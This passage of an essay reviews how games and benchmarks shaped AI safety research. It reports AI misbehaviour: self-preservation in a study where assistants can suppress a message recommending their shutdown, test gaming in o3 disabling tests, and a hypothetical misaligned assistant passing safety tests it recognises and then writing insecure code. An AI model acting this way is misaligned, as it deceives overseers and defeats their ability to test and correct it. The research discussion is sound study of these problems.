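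They attribute this partly to career incentives, because the safest way to get published was to improve slightly on the best existing method. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, adds that deep networks are hard to understand, which made it harder to judge them by anything except their scores. Researchers may also have switched for the good reason that deep learning worked better, and we can't tell these motives apart by counting papers.

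Ensmenger made a similar argument about chess tournaments, but games play almost no part in this later history. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) also traces AI's competitive culture without them, through a 1960s collection of handwritten characters, the DARPA contests and the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for predicting customers' ratings 10% more accurately. The winning entry in 2009 combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the gain didn't justify the engineering work. By then the company had also started streaming films and could see what people actually watched. The leaderboard didn't measure the engineering work required, the usefulness of predicted ratings for streaming, or the loss of privacy that led to a lawsuit.

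The same pattern appears in language research. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered benchmarks becoming dominant in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some thought the field had become too large for people to track progress through personal contacts.

These studies support the idea that researchers drift towards what they can measure. They are evidence against games having a special role, because the same thing happened with recorded speech, photographs and film ratings. They mostly concern which methods researchers chose, and only indirectly which problems they worked on.

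### Four problems that may have been neglected

A game with one player, one score and a fully visible board leaves out several parts of the alignment problem. Researchers seem especially likely to have neglected four of them: overseers who see only part of what happens, people who want different things, many AI systems acting at once, and the institutions around those systems.

Researchers have recently given **partial sight** a good deal of attention. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention partial information only briefly, but theorists have since analysed off switches and human feedback when each side has private knowledge. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, apply game theory to safety tests. Suppose a coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned one writes insecure code 1% of the time.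 If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall from 1:1 to

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ : 1, or about 1 : 23,000

That calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use. A misaligned assistant that could recognise every test might pass all 1,000 and write insecure code later. Passing would then be no evidence of alignment, so the odds would still be 1:1. The mathematics for such problems is decades old, so the delay is consistent with a bias towards simpler settings, but equally with researchers having had no AI system, until recently, that could tell a test from real use.

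The company map has no category for **conflicting values**. Delaney and colleagues describe research on human feedback as training AI to make decisions that humans would approve of if they knew the relevant details, which leaves open what to do when people disagree. Some work addresses this. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot, and in 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, a collection of feedback on language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Both projects record disagreement, which is easier than deciding whose view should prevail.

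There is now research on **many interacting systems**, an area the map showed as blank. Vaid has studied how cheating spreads from one agent to another, and in 2025 Lewis Hammond and a large group of co-authors published a survey of the risks. The map is also out of date on simple demonstrations of misalignment built for study. Only one of its 80 papers built one, and Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to build them. Anthropic has since published several.

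The case that **institutions** have been neglected is stronger, though nobody quoted here has measured the neglect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harm from AI, the most neglected defence. They give no figures, and they had an interest in making the claim because they were announcing an organisation that will study resilience. Dobbe (2025) returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report whose title sums up his complaint. The company map can't settle the matter, because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on the settings in which AI systems operate.

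### Other reasons to pick a problem

Commercial incentives explain the largest category in the company map better than games do. Human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass their makers. Delaney and colleagues considered reputation, regulation and usefulness as commercial incentives. They expect multi-agent safety to progress slowly without outside money because companies have little reason to pay for it.

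Cost and access also affect what researchers study and how. A student can run a gridworld on a laptop, and in 2017 there were no capable language agents to test instead. The developers of the Watson cancer adviser used guidelines because they couldn't get patient records, a reason unrelated to games. Interpretability suits universities partly because researchers can study small models and publish the results.

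Training affects which problems people notice. Andrus and colleagues found that most courses on the social side of computing were for undergraduates, so graduate students, who do much of the research, could miss them. Someone with a computer science degree knows how to program a box-pushing puzzle but may not know how to find out why managers at a car company stopped checking on their drivers.

Funders can also set the agenda directly. DARPA chose the tasks in its contests, broke them into parts and decided how to score them. Researchers went along with this because money was scarce, though one complained that it was like being back in first grade.

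These explanations are hard to separate from the influence of games. A student may choose a gridworld because it is cheap to run, and then choose a problem that fits in it. The student's budget would be the original cause, but the game would still have influenced the choice of problem. Isolating the effect of games would require comparing researchers who had similar budgets, training and funders but different environments available. The closest case is multi-agent safety at DeepMind, which had money, models and multiplayer games, so weak incentives are the most plausible explanation for the lack of papers.

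### Code and proofs

Some safety researchers have moved to settings much more like the inbox. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 23 language models in 11 simulated settings, most of them offices. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress one that recommends shutting the assistant down.

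Researchers varied 12 features of these settings. Six, such as a threat to replace the system, should matter to a system that pursues goals strategically. The other six, such as the date or general instructions about how to behave, have less to do with strategy. Across more than 600,000 runs, the two groups of features explained misbehaviour about equally well. More capable models seemed more sensitive to a conflict between their goals and people's, though models varied a lot.

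No game score measures whether an assistant has wrongly suppressed a message. Järviniemi and colleagues used language models as judges and revised the judges' instructions until mistakes were rare. Misbehaviour was so uncommon at first that they had to alter the scenarios to produce any. The overall rate therefore means little, so they compared rates between versions of a scenario instead. Researchers can work without an exact score, but doing so takes more work and judgement.

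Other researchers rely on tasks that a computer can mark, such as the mathematics problems in Kenton and colleagues' debates and EleutherAI's programming problems. Like games, these tasks have a definite result and can be attempted as often as the researcher wants, but they are less isolated from the world outside the task. Kovařík and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's o3 "solved" a difficult programming task by disabling the tests. Code is also useful in itself, so what researchers learn about coding agents applies directly to work that people do.

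Tasks with easily checked results may now attract too much attention, as games may once have done. Kapoor and colleagues observe that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI has improved rapidly on such tasks, but the researchers see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones. In their first open-ended trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote.

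The rejections show that a gap existed at the time of the trials, but not that it is growing. Showing that would take repeated trials with newer models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run. A large gap would matter for safety research because a model that behaves well when a program marks its work might behave differently when nobody can mark it.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that benchmarks of AI ability are heavily skewed towards things AI already does well, and that abilities such as social reasoning, memory for events and awareness of one's own thinking go largely unmeasured. Research on misbehaviour could be skewed in a similar way, towards problems that are easy to check. An agent that tampers with a test leaves a record in the files, but an assistant that gives subtly self-serving advice may leave nothing to check. Without a count of how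 often researchers study each kind of problem, this is only a plausible worry.

### The case for starting with what can be checked

Many researchers would call this good scientific practice rather than a bias, because shared data can expose results that don't hold up on other data. In an example from Orr and Kang's history, two researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people and used them to compare methods that other teams had tested only on their own data. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% on the shared characters.

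Checkable tasks can also help an unpopular idea. Linguists had dismissed statistical speech recognition as "dumb engineering" before it won DARPA's contests. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and thinks researchers might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks such as ImageNet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Koch and Peterson, despite their criticism, conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because it adopted this kind of evaluation.

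Safety researchers have particular reason to want firm answers, because much of their early work consisted of arguments that nobody could test. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, critics still complain that studies of misbehaving models are anecdotal and lack proper controls. A game or a programming test makes it easy to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

But the defence depends on researchers moving on to the harder problems. The career incentives that Koch and Peterson describe discourage this, because a small improvement on an established test is easier to publish than a first attempt at something nobody can score. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare safety research in simulations to the use of flight simulators in aviation. Aircraft makers also test their planes in the air, but real-world tests of robots and other physical AI systems were relatively rare in the papers Gyevnar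 and Kasirzadeh reviewed.
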